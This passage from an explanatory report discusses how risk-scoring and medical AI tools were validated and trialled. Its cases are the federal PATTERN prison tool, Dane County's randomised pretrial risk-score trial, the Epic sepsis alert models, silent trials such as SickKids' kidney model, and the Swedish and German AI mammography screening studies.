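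For violence, the error was in the opposite direction. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be arrested for a violent offense than white men with the same score. All these figures depend on arrests, which reflect where police patrol as well as what people do. The Bureau is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure that uses convictions. The National Institute of Justice calls the racial disparity its leading concern but has found no solution beyond a change to the cut-offs in 2022, which reduced the effect.

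### How staff produced the scores

Everyone in these studies left prison before PATTERN came into use. The researchers calculated the scores themselves from old records, so the results can't show how well prison staff calculated them.

The Bureau prepared a field manual and a scoring sheet for version 1.2. It is unclear when case managers received training, or how often two of them would have given the same prisoner the same score. Case managers calculated reassessments by hand until August 2021, more than a year and a half after the launch. Since then, software has calculated them at the press of a button, using information from SENTRY, the Bureau's records system.

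Automation should have ended addition errors, but the software carries over any mistake in the records. GAO found that staff recorded refusals and participation in courses inconsistently, but records of completed courses, which affect the score, were mostly accurate. The Bureau scores people waiting for a place on an equivalency course as enrolled, while the researchers who validated the tool did not. The difference changes a man's score on the general scale by one point and a woman's by three.

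About a quarter of the 57,902 people who arrived between June 2022 and March 2024 also had their first risk assessment late, after the Bureau's 28-day limit. A delay can postpone the higher rate of credit, because a prisoner needs two assessments to qualify for it. Staff told GAO that the system sometimes recorded nothing when they pressed the button. The Bureau had planned to introduce a monthly automatic reassessment in September 2023, but in December 2025 it said it would start this work only after replacing SENTRY. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a central office to oversee time credits and produce training materials.

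Outsiders can check the published results fairly closely. The 2024 revalidation reports how many people in each risk category did and did not reoffend, by sex and race, so readers can recalculate the error rates. The individual records behind those tables came from the Bureau's research office. A Justice Department library entry calls *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) the first external validation, but Labrecque and Hester, though independent of the developers, were contractors for the department.

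### The experiment in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment for people whom the police have recently arrested. It uses nine factors, mainly past convictions and missed court dates, plus age. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing court and of new criminal activity, and a flag for the risk of violence. It does not use race or sex, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a paper by the trial's researchers. A second step combines the scores with local policy to recommend conditions of release.

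In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides at a first hearing whether the person can leave on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or must pay cash bail. The commissioner can ignore the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 cash bail. The commissioner thought it was a close call, followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond.

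The county's justice council wanted a risk score partly because of concerns about racial disparities, and agreed to test it with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. Court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case. The court numbered cases in order of arrival, and the case number determined whether the commissioner and the lawyers saw the result. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the lab followed the cases for two years.

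Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. This table shows their decisions for people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, the second-highest level:

| Decision | Commissioner saw the PSA | Commissioner did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
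| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The changed decisions had no detectable effect on outcomes. Across all cases, 28 per cent of people whose commissioner saw the PSA had new criminal activity before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent of the others. There were also no significant differences in missed court dates, violence, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

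Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons but are sure of neither. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in this county, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

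### What a randomised introduction adds

PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) is a more conventional study of the same tool, a local validation in South Dakota. It tests how well the scores predict missed court dates and new arrests, including by race and gender. This kind of study can show that a score doesn't work locally, and it would have been a sensible first step in Dane County. But it can't show whether officials will act on the score or whether anyone will benefit if they do.

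The revalidations show that PATTERN can rank people by risk, but they don't show that using it reduces crime. Comparing the years before and after its launch doesn't settle that question, because the first people to leave federal prison with a PATTERN score did so as the pandemic was altering releases, policing and arrests. If the Bureau had introduced the tool at random, the pandemic would have affected both the people scored with it and those who weren't, and a difference between the two groups could still have reflected the tool's effect.

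Random assignment also helps with missing outcomes. If a commissioner sets bail and the person stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the Dane County trial to develop a test of whether the PSA improves judges' ability to classify people correctly, despite the missing outcomes. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the same trial to look for better scoring rules.

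### Objections to the experiment

Splitting cases evenly by case number was defensible as long as nobody knew whether the PSA would bring any benefit and commissioners kept their discretion. The split can seem unfair because a case number influenced whether someone had to pay for their freedom. Among people with a score of 5, showing commissioners the PSA cut the share of signature bonds by 13 percentage points, a real cost to those who then had to find the money. Introducing the PSA for everyone would have imposed that cost on twice as many people.

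The trial can rule out a large benefit more confidently than a small one. If 13 per cent of decisions change and bail deters 5 per cent of people, new criminal activity would change by about 0.65 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 70,000 cases in each group, probably far more than one county could supply in 30 months. Griffin and colleagues' summary doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't work out how small an effect the trial could have detected.

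The same commissioners also handled cases both with and without the score. A commissioner who sees the PSA in half of his cases may learn what it tends to recommend and apply that to the others, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this sort of problem by dividing the Dane County cases among simulated judges with different biases and recalculating the effect.

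Two years of follow-up is short for measuring how a week in jail affects someone's job or later convictions, and the study tracked its main outcomes only until the criminal case ended. The county did not wait even that long. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, told court users that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The council heard the final results four years later. The county had spent years gathering good evidence, then expanded the tool's use without it. A better plan would have kept the random split, or paused the PSA, until at least the first full year of cases had a result.

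More evidence may come from Utah, where the lab ran a similar trial in four counties. Judges there made the first decision from written files, without a hearing. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers obtained the same documents, so they know much more about what information each judge had.

The federal prisons had less freedom than Dane County to run a randomised trial. Three years of follow-up could not fit within the 210-day deadline, and the First Step Act required a risk level for every prisoner, so withholding PATTERN from half of them would probably have been unlawful. The Bureau could still have randomised choices that the law left open. When it automated reassessments in 2021, for instance, it could have started with a random half of its prisons while staff in the others kept scoring by hand for a few months. Comparing the two sets of scores would have shown how consistently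 staff had been scoring.

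## Sepsis alerts and silent trials in hospitals

A hospital running a silent trial hides a new system's output in every case, usually for some months before launch, whereas the court in Dane County hid the risk score in half of the cases. Many US hospitals skipped this step when they introduced automated sepsis alerts, including the most widely studied one, which came from the company that supplied their patient record software.

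### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Early signs such as a fast pulse or a fever are also common in patients without sepsis, so staff can easily miss it.

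Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model ran inside Epic's records system, so hospitals that already used Epic could switch it on without buying a separate product. Every 15 minutes, it added up weighted items from a patient's record to score the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. If the score passed a threshold, the system alerted staff.

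Epic had tested the model at three sites and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. An AUC measures how well the scores rank patients, not how many alerts a ward will receive or how early they will come. Hospitals could have found this out by testing the model on their own patients, but Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without this testing.

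### The Michigan validation of 2021

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and published the results in 2021. The AUC was 0.63, with a sensitivity of 33 per cent, a false positive rate of 17 per cent and a positive predictive value of 12 per cent, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. These rates imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis and about 180 set off an alert. About 22 of those 180 had sepsis, and the other 158 were false alarms. The model missed the remaining 44 patients with sepsis.

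A nurse who answered these alerts would have needed to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Each assessment takes time away from other patients, and after a week of false alarms the nurse may start to respond more slowly. Two-thirds of the patients with sepsis never had an alert, so the absence of one offered little reassurance.

The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the order could raise the score and trigger an alert about a problem they had already noticed. Such an alert would count as correct in a validation study but be of no use on the ward. Wong and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gap between Epic's results and other people's. Another is that the earlier studies compared the scores with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria.

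The sensitivity of 33 per cent applies to one threshold, and a hospital can lower the threshold to catch more cases. But the AUC does not depend on the threshold, and Michigan's was well below Epic's range. The meta-analysis pooled three independent studies, covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays, and found an AUC of 0.65, with far more variation between sites than chance would explain. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments in Texas. Wong and colleagues list this study among several that found the model poor at telling patients with sepsis from the rest. Because results vary this much between sites, another hospital couldn't safely rely on either Michigan's figures or Epic's.

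### Version 2

Epic responded to these criticisms with a second version, released in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and Epic trains it on each hospital's own past patients. It also uses a clinical definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues' source for those figures is a video meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025, so hospitals may have had no published report to consult.

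Their own study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each one switched to version 2. To compare the sites fairly, they used the threshold at each site that would catch 60 per cent of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed to catch 60% | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
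| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7 to 14 per cent. When version 2 was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the usual signs that staff suspect sepsis. That is a real improvement, because staff can use a warning that comes before they suspect sepsis themselves.

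Each hospital still has to test the model itself, because training on local patients did not make the scores comparable between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. The model also did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

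The last column of the table concerns patients the researchers excluded. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60 to about 42 per cent.

False alarms remained common. At the same thresholds, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total, but the alerts that remain are no more accurate. The AUCs in the table count each hospital stay once. When Wong and colleagues counted each prediction separately, the AUCs for sepsis at any point in the stay fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Many researchers count each stay once, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level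 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but this gives the model credit for any high score during a long stay. Counting each prediction is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses have to judge each alert as it appears.

The results may also overstate the model's performance, because staff could see the alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small. Wong and colleagues say testing both versions silently would have been ideal but wasn't feasible, because the hospitals depended on the alerts. A hospital could still have run version 2 silently while version 1 kept sending alerts. Doctors' responses to the old alerts would have affected the results a little, but the hospital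 would have known its threshold before launch.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### How a silent trial works

A silent trial tests a model's speed as well as its accuracy, because long delays can make it impractical to use, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. For a sepsis model, the trial might go as follows:

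1. The hospital connects the model to its live records. The model can use a blood result only once the laboratory has entered it, even if a nurse took the sample two hours earlier.
2. A separate team stores each score with the time, in a place where the ward staff can't see it. Doctors and nurses treat patients as usual.
3. Once patients have gone home, reviewers who haven't seen the scores record which of them had sepsis and when it began, using a definition chosen before the trial.
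4. The team replays the stored scores at many thresholds. For each one it counts the cases caught, the hours of warning and the number of alerts per shift, and asks the ward how many alerts it could handle.
5. The team repeats the counts by age, sex, ethnicity and ward, and works out who would receive each alert and what they would do about it.
6. Someone with the authority to refuse compares the results with the gate, and the hospital launches the model, corrects it or drops it.

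The trial has to run long enough to include enough patients with sepsis. In Wong and colleagues' study, the sepsis rate was about 3.3 per cent. At that rate, 3,000 hospital stays would include roughly 100 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60 per cent to within about 10 percentage points. The estimate for a subgroup with only ten of those cases would still be very uncertain.

A team can also test the model on difficult inputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends such stress tests before the next stage, for example with X-rays or scans distorted by metal implants. If the team corrects the model after seeing the results, it needs a second trial on new patients, because the first group's results were used to develop the model.

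### The kidney model at SickKids

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto followed this sequence with a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The swelling goes away by itself in many infants, but others need surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The model used two ultrasound images to estimate whether a kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. The hospital hoped to spare some children the invasive test and to operate sooner on others.

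*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the test of a model that the researchers had developed on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. The model did well on a random fifth of that data. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on the scans of children who came to the clinic, without showing the results to the doctors. They later recorded which children the doctors had decided to operate on.

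| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial (523 scans) | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Same scans after correction | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Second silent trial (711 scans) | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed. This gave it perfect sensitivity, so reporting sensitivity alone would have made the model look excellent even though it did not distinguish obstructed kidneys from unobstructed ones.

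The team suspected three differences between the trial and the old records. The children in the trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, the balance between left and right kidneys was different, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Adding the child's age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The cause turned out to be the file format, which was JPEG for the old scans and PNG for the new ones. JPEG compression discards some fine detail and alters the image slightly, and the model had probably come to depend on those alterations. When the researchers saved the new scans as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

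They then retrained the model on both sets of scans and tested it on new patients in a second silent trial, where the AUC was 0.91. A test on old records could not have found the fault, because all the old files had the same format. Doctors would probably have noticed a model that flagged every child, but perhaps only after it had worried some parents or prompted an unnecessary test. A smaller loss of accuracy would have been much harder for them to notice, and detecting it requires the record of later outcomes.

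The corrected model still raised many false alarms. The second trial included 75 obstructed scans and 636 others, and the model would have flagged about 73 of the obstructed scans and 293 of the others, so only about one flag in five would have been correct. The team had chosen the threshold to favour sensitivity because it considered a missed obstruction particularly harmful.

Kwong and colleagues say that the model correctly cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys in every subgroup, but their table gives 48 per cent for children with swelling on the left side. The table also gives a sensitivity of 100 per cent for girls, but this is based on six obstructed scans. A model that missed one obstruction in four would have about an 18 per cent chance of catching all six.

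Using surgery as the outcome also had a weakness, because the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon and the family. The later *Personalized Medicine in Pediatric Urology* reports strong results at several children's hospitals for an index based on such scans. In *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis* (Khondker, Hua and colleagues, 2025), the SickKids team and colleagues elsewhere found that using several scans was not necessarily better than using one.

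### What other silent trials have measured

Few published trials can be followed in this much detail. The scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues in *Nature Health* examined silent trials of medical AI worldwide. It is part of Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration writing guidance on such trials. In its February 2026 statement, Adelaide University said the review found huge variations in how researchers run the trials and what they measure. Some trials used AI metrics with no clinical use, and others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in the clinical setting.

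A hospital therefore learns very little from hearing that a product has "passed a silent trial". The trial may have produced an AUC but nothing about missing data, alerts per shift or the groups in which the model did worse. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortage of evidence from the later stages, with only 18 studies or reports meeting its criteria for research on clinical AI after development. Evidence from live use was limited and came mostly from rich countries, and much of it was about radiology.

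Melissa McCradden, who leads Project CANAIRI, wants silent trials to be mandatory when medicine adopts AI. She and three of her co-authors on the SickKids study also helped write the project's 2025 paper, so the best worked example, the SickKids study, comes from people who already favoured the method. The example is more convincing because they published an embarrassing failure of their own model. A requirement would do the most good once the guidance is ready, because without guidance hospitals could comply by running the sort of minimal trial that the review criticised.

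### Limits of a silent trial

A silent trial can't show whether staff would have acted on a warning. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent trial of software that reads tissue samples also can't directly establish whether the software would reduce pathologists' workload or reporting time.

The response of staff may matter as much as the model's accuracy. A study of TREWS, another sepsis system, covered 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. After adjustment for patient differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cautions that the study did not randomise how quickly staff responded. Staff may have responded faster on well-run wards or to patients who were easier to diagnose and treat. A randomised trial would give better evidence of whether showing the alerts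 saves lives.

Hiding the output can also put researchers in a difficult position. Suppose a member of the trial team sees a very high sepsis score for a patient the doctors are about to send home. If she tells them, the patient may benefit, but the score is no longer hidden in that case, and if she does this often, the trial can't measure what it was designed to measure. If she says nothing and the patient dies, the family will reasonably ask why she didn't warn the doctors.

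The argument for a silent trial is that nobody yet knows whether the score is right. At the positive predictive values in Wong and colleagues' study, between 74 and 87 per cent of alerts were false, and acting on them would have given many patients unnecessary tests and antibiotics. This argument weakens as good results accumulate, and it is weaker for sepsis than for hydronephrosis, where doctors will scan the child again in a few months anyway. A hospital can avoid much of the problem if nobody looks at individual scores until the outcome is known. Otherwise it should decide before the trial which scores justify a call to the ward, and appoint someone outside the team to end the trial early if the evidence becomes strong enough.

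Small hospitals have difficulty running silent trials. Kwong and colleagues say a trial needs enough patients, AI expertise, data storage, close cooperation between doctors and researchers, and a senior clinician who can find the money. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year would need 18 months to collect 100 sepsis cases at the rate given earlier. Several small hospitals could share a trial and a technical team, but each would still have to check its own data feed and threshold.

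### The drug-trial model

Some researchers have tried to fit silent trials into a longer sequence, modelled on the phases of drug research. Jacqueline You and colleagues from Stanford and Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, proposed one such framework in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe its four phases:

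| Phase | Aim | Main work | Clinicians see the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Tests on old records or in silent mode, checks for bias | No |
| 2 | Efficacy | Hidden predictions on live data, plans for who will act on them | Little or not at all |
| 3 | Effectiveness | Use in several clinical settings, comparison with current care | Yes |
| 4 | Monitoring | Checks for errors, bias and declining accuracy, updates or withdrawal | Yes |

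The third phase compares care with and without the tool, which fills the largest gap in a silent trial. For example, Stanford and Mass General Brigham piloted software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They compared the drafts with notes written by clinicians and measured burnout. The framework covers products from outside suppliers, so a hospital could have used it for the Epic model. It also makes hospitals consider costs early, including training and maintenance, which might stop a pilot that would be too expensive to expand.

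The boundary between the first two phases is less clear, since a silent trial could belong to either. Anbil and Khot describe each phase's aims and activities but give no numerical conditions for moving to the next, so a hospital could complete all four with a model that was never good enough. To prevent this, the hospital would have to set its own conditions, such as a minimum sensitivity at no more than a set number of alerts per shift.

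Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a phased framework in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, drawing on drug and device trials while pointing out the differences. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, which sets out the SALIENT framework, lists several more, each with three to seven phases. Hospitals can find a phased framework more easily than they can get someone to stop a project between stages.

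The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a pill contains the same substance everywhere and from year to year, while the same software can need a threshold of 14 in one hospital and 37 in another, and its supplier may change it after the trial. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes trials with continuous monitoring and validation for systems that keep learning while in use. That may suit a system that changes every week, but for one that changes every few years, like Epic's, it is simpler to treat each new version as a new product and start again with a silent trial.

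### Results and training before launch

After completing a silent trial, a hospital can show staff the local results before the first live alert. It is unclear how often hospitals do this, or what ward staff knew about the accuracy of either Epic model. When the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study moved to version 2, the only change they made to the clinical workflow was the model that triggered the alerts, which made the comparison cleaner. But a nurse who had learned to distrust the old alerts would have had no reason to treat the new ones differently unless somebody told her they were more often right.

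Staff also need to know which patients a model was tested on. The American Medical Association article *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* describes a doctor whose hospital had just introduced a tool for predicting deaths. The tool put a child's risk of dying at 85 per cent. The doctor knew this was wrong. Nobody had tested the tool on children or remembered to restrict it to adults. She caught the mistake because the figure was absurd, but a more plausible false score, such as 20 per cent, might have gone unnoticed and changed the child's care.

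The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) suggests that before buying, hospitals ask about such limits, accuracy in the relevant patient groups, and how the supplier handles updates. That information often goes to a purchasing committee, and the hospital has to make a separate effort to get it to the wards. For a sepsis alert, one page would probably be enough to give the share of alerts that proved correct in the silent trial, the share of cases missed, the groups with too few patients to judge, and a reminder that a patient without a blood count may have no usable score.

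Anbil and Khot mention developing training programmes under phase 4, when a tool is already in wide use, which is too late for the first patients. Phase 2 is a better time, because that is when the hospital decides who will act on the output, and the trial supplies real local cases for teaching. Nurses could look at the early signs in a patient the model missed, or judge ten alerts without knowing which were false.

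How a hospital launches a tool affects how much training it can give. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) notes that a phased launch spreads the work of training and support teams over more time, and would reserve organisation-wide launches for simple, urgently needed tools. Stanford released its note-drafting software in stages and offered doctors articles, presentations and individual or group sessions, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Optional training was reasonable there because doctors chose whether to use the software and reviewed each note. A sepsis alert reaches everyone on the ward, including temporary staff on a night shift, so the hospital should train them before it switches the alert on.

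## AI in breast cancer screening

AI for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) has gone through more stages of testing than the sepsis alerts had. Researchers first ran it on stored images. A Swedish team then tested it in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, with a safety check partway through. The team followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

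### Double reading and the roles of AI

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They recall the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer, and can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a second radiologist has to read about 2,300 women's images to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

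AI can score each woman's images for risk, so that only women with high scores get two readers (triage). It can mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to look at again. It can also replace one of the two readers, or act as a third reader that sends extra cases to the consensus meeting.

These roles carry different risks. If the software only marks suspicious areas, a radiologist can dismiss a bad mark in a few seconds. If it is used for triage and wrongly gives a mammogram a low score, the mammogram does not go to the second radiologist, who might have caught the cancer.

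### Tests on stored images

Most early studies used old mammograms from women whose diagnoses the researchers already knew. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one in which AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83 to 86 per cent. Their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, rose from 77 to 79 per cent. On its own, the same software did better than 61 per cent of 101 radiologists on images from earlier studies.

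These comparisons may overstate the software's advantage over radiologists. The review also found that AI outperformed radiologists who read images for a study, but performed about as well as radiologists had in ordinary screening. Radiologists may read differently in a study because no patient's treatment depends on their answer.

Triage depends on how well the scores sort women by risk. In studies cited by Lång and colleagues of the version they later used in their trial, women given the highest of ten risk scores had 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening. They also had 45 per cent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round.

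When researchers test the software on stored images, it may flag a woman whom radiologists cleared years ago. Nobody did a biopsy at the time, so researchers can only check whether she developed cancer later. A study of Google's AI did this by following 125,000 women from five NHS screening services for 39 months, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists in*. Stored images also cannot show how a radiologist would have acted on the software's advice.

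### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested radiologists and software together. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. Women could opt out, but only 0.2 per cent did. After a radiographer took the images, a computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew the assignment, but the radiologists did.

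The software was Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gave each woman in the AI group a score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read her images. The table shows the results for the first 40,000 women in that group.

| AI score | Readers | Marks on suspicious areas | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
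| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software could not score another 306 women, who had ordinary double reading. It gave a special flag to the roughly 1 per cent of women with the highest scores.

In MASAI, sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit in Malmö read all the images. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. The same radiologists therefore worked both with and without the AI score, a weakness MASAI shares with the Dane County trial.

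### The condition for continuing

The team planned to analyze safety once 80,000 women had enrolled. It expected double reading to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate was 3 per 1,000 or lower. The main fear was that single reading would miss cancers.

The team extracted the data on 12 September 2022 and had a preliminary result a week later. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, so the trial continued.

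This check was a proper gate, but a lenient one. At a rate of 3 per 1,000, the AI group would have detected two-fifths fewer cancers than expected, or about 80 fewer among 40,000 women. A rate of 4 per 1,000 would have passed despite a shortfall of one-fifth. The check also came after about three-quarters of the eventual participants had enrolled.

Small losses are hard to detect early, because cancer is rare in screening. The unit did monitor its overall recall rate throughout, and a fall could have warned the team sooner that readers might be missing cancers. An extra check of the results at 40,000 women would still have been sensible, even if it could only have detected a very large loss.

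### Cancers, recalls and workload

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for the whole trial. The last two rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

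| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

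Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers, with 44 per cent fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Of these, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue, and most of the invasive ones were small. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not yet grown into surrounding tissue and might never have.

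Finding more cancers is not always better, because treating a harmless one exposes a woman to unnecessary surgery or drugs. Hernström and colleagues point out that screening with AI found no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless, than screening without it. It also found more triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive (16 compared with 6). But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100, and the number of tumours over 20 mm hardly changed.

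The trial can't separate the effects of the AI's scores, its marks and the instructions to readers. Other trials have used AI differently. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI detected 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8 per cent in the AI-STREAM trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pools the three trials but advises against using the combined figure, because the trials addressed different questions.

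### Why interval cancers are the harder test

A screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding tumours that would never have caused symptoms. Its interval cancer rate falls only if it catches cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within the next year or two. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so preventing them matters more to women.

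Interval cancers take much longer to count than cancers found at screening. The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 participants because fewer than two women in 1,000 have an interval cancer. Each woman also needed at least two years of follow-up, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman enrolled.

The team decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 per cent, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

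The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. In total, the AI group had about 420 known cancers and the other group 355, although random assignment should have given them roughly equal numbers to begin with.

Chance may explain part of that gap. Some of the extra cancers were probably early ones that double reading would have found at the next screening, and others may have been harmless. The next round should help to distinguish the two, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers if the extra ones were found early. The improvement in sensitivity can't distinguish them, because finding a harmless cancer at screening also raises sensitivity.

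This is still unusually strong evidence, because the trial halved the number of readers for most women and found no sign that more cancers were missed.

### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

Germany's PRAIM study, whose main report is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was much larger, with 463,094 women. Radiologists chose whether to use AI, so the study shows how they used it in ordinary work. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the cancer detection rates as 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recalls were slightly less common with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

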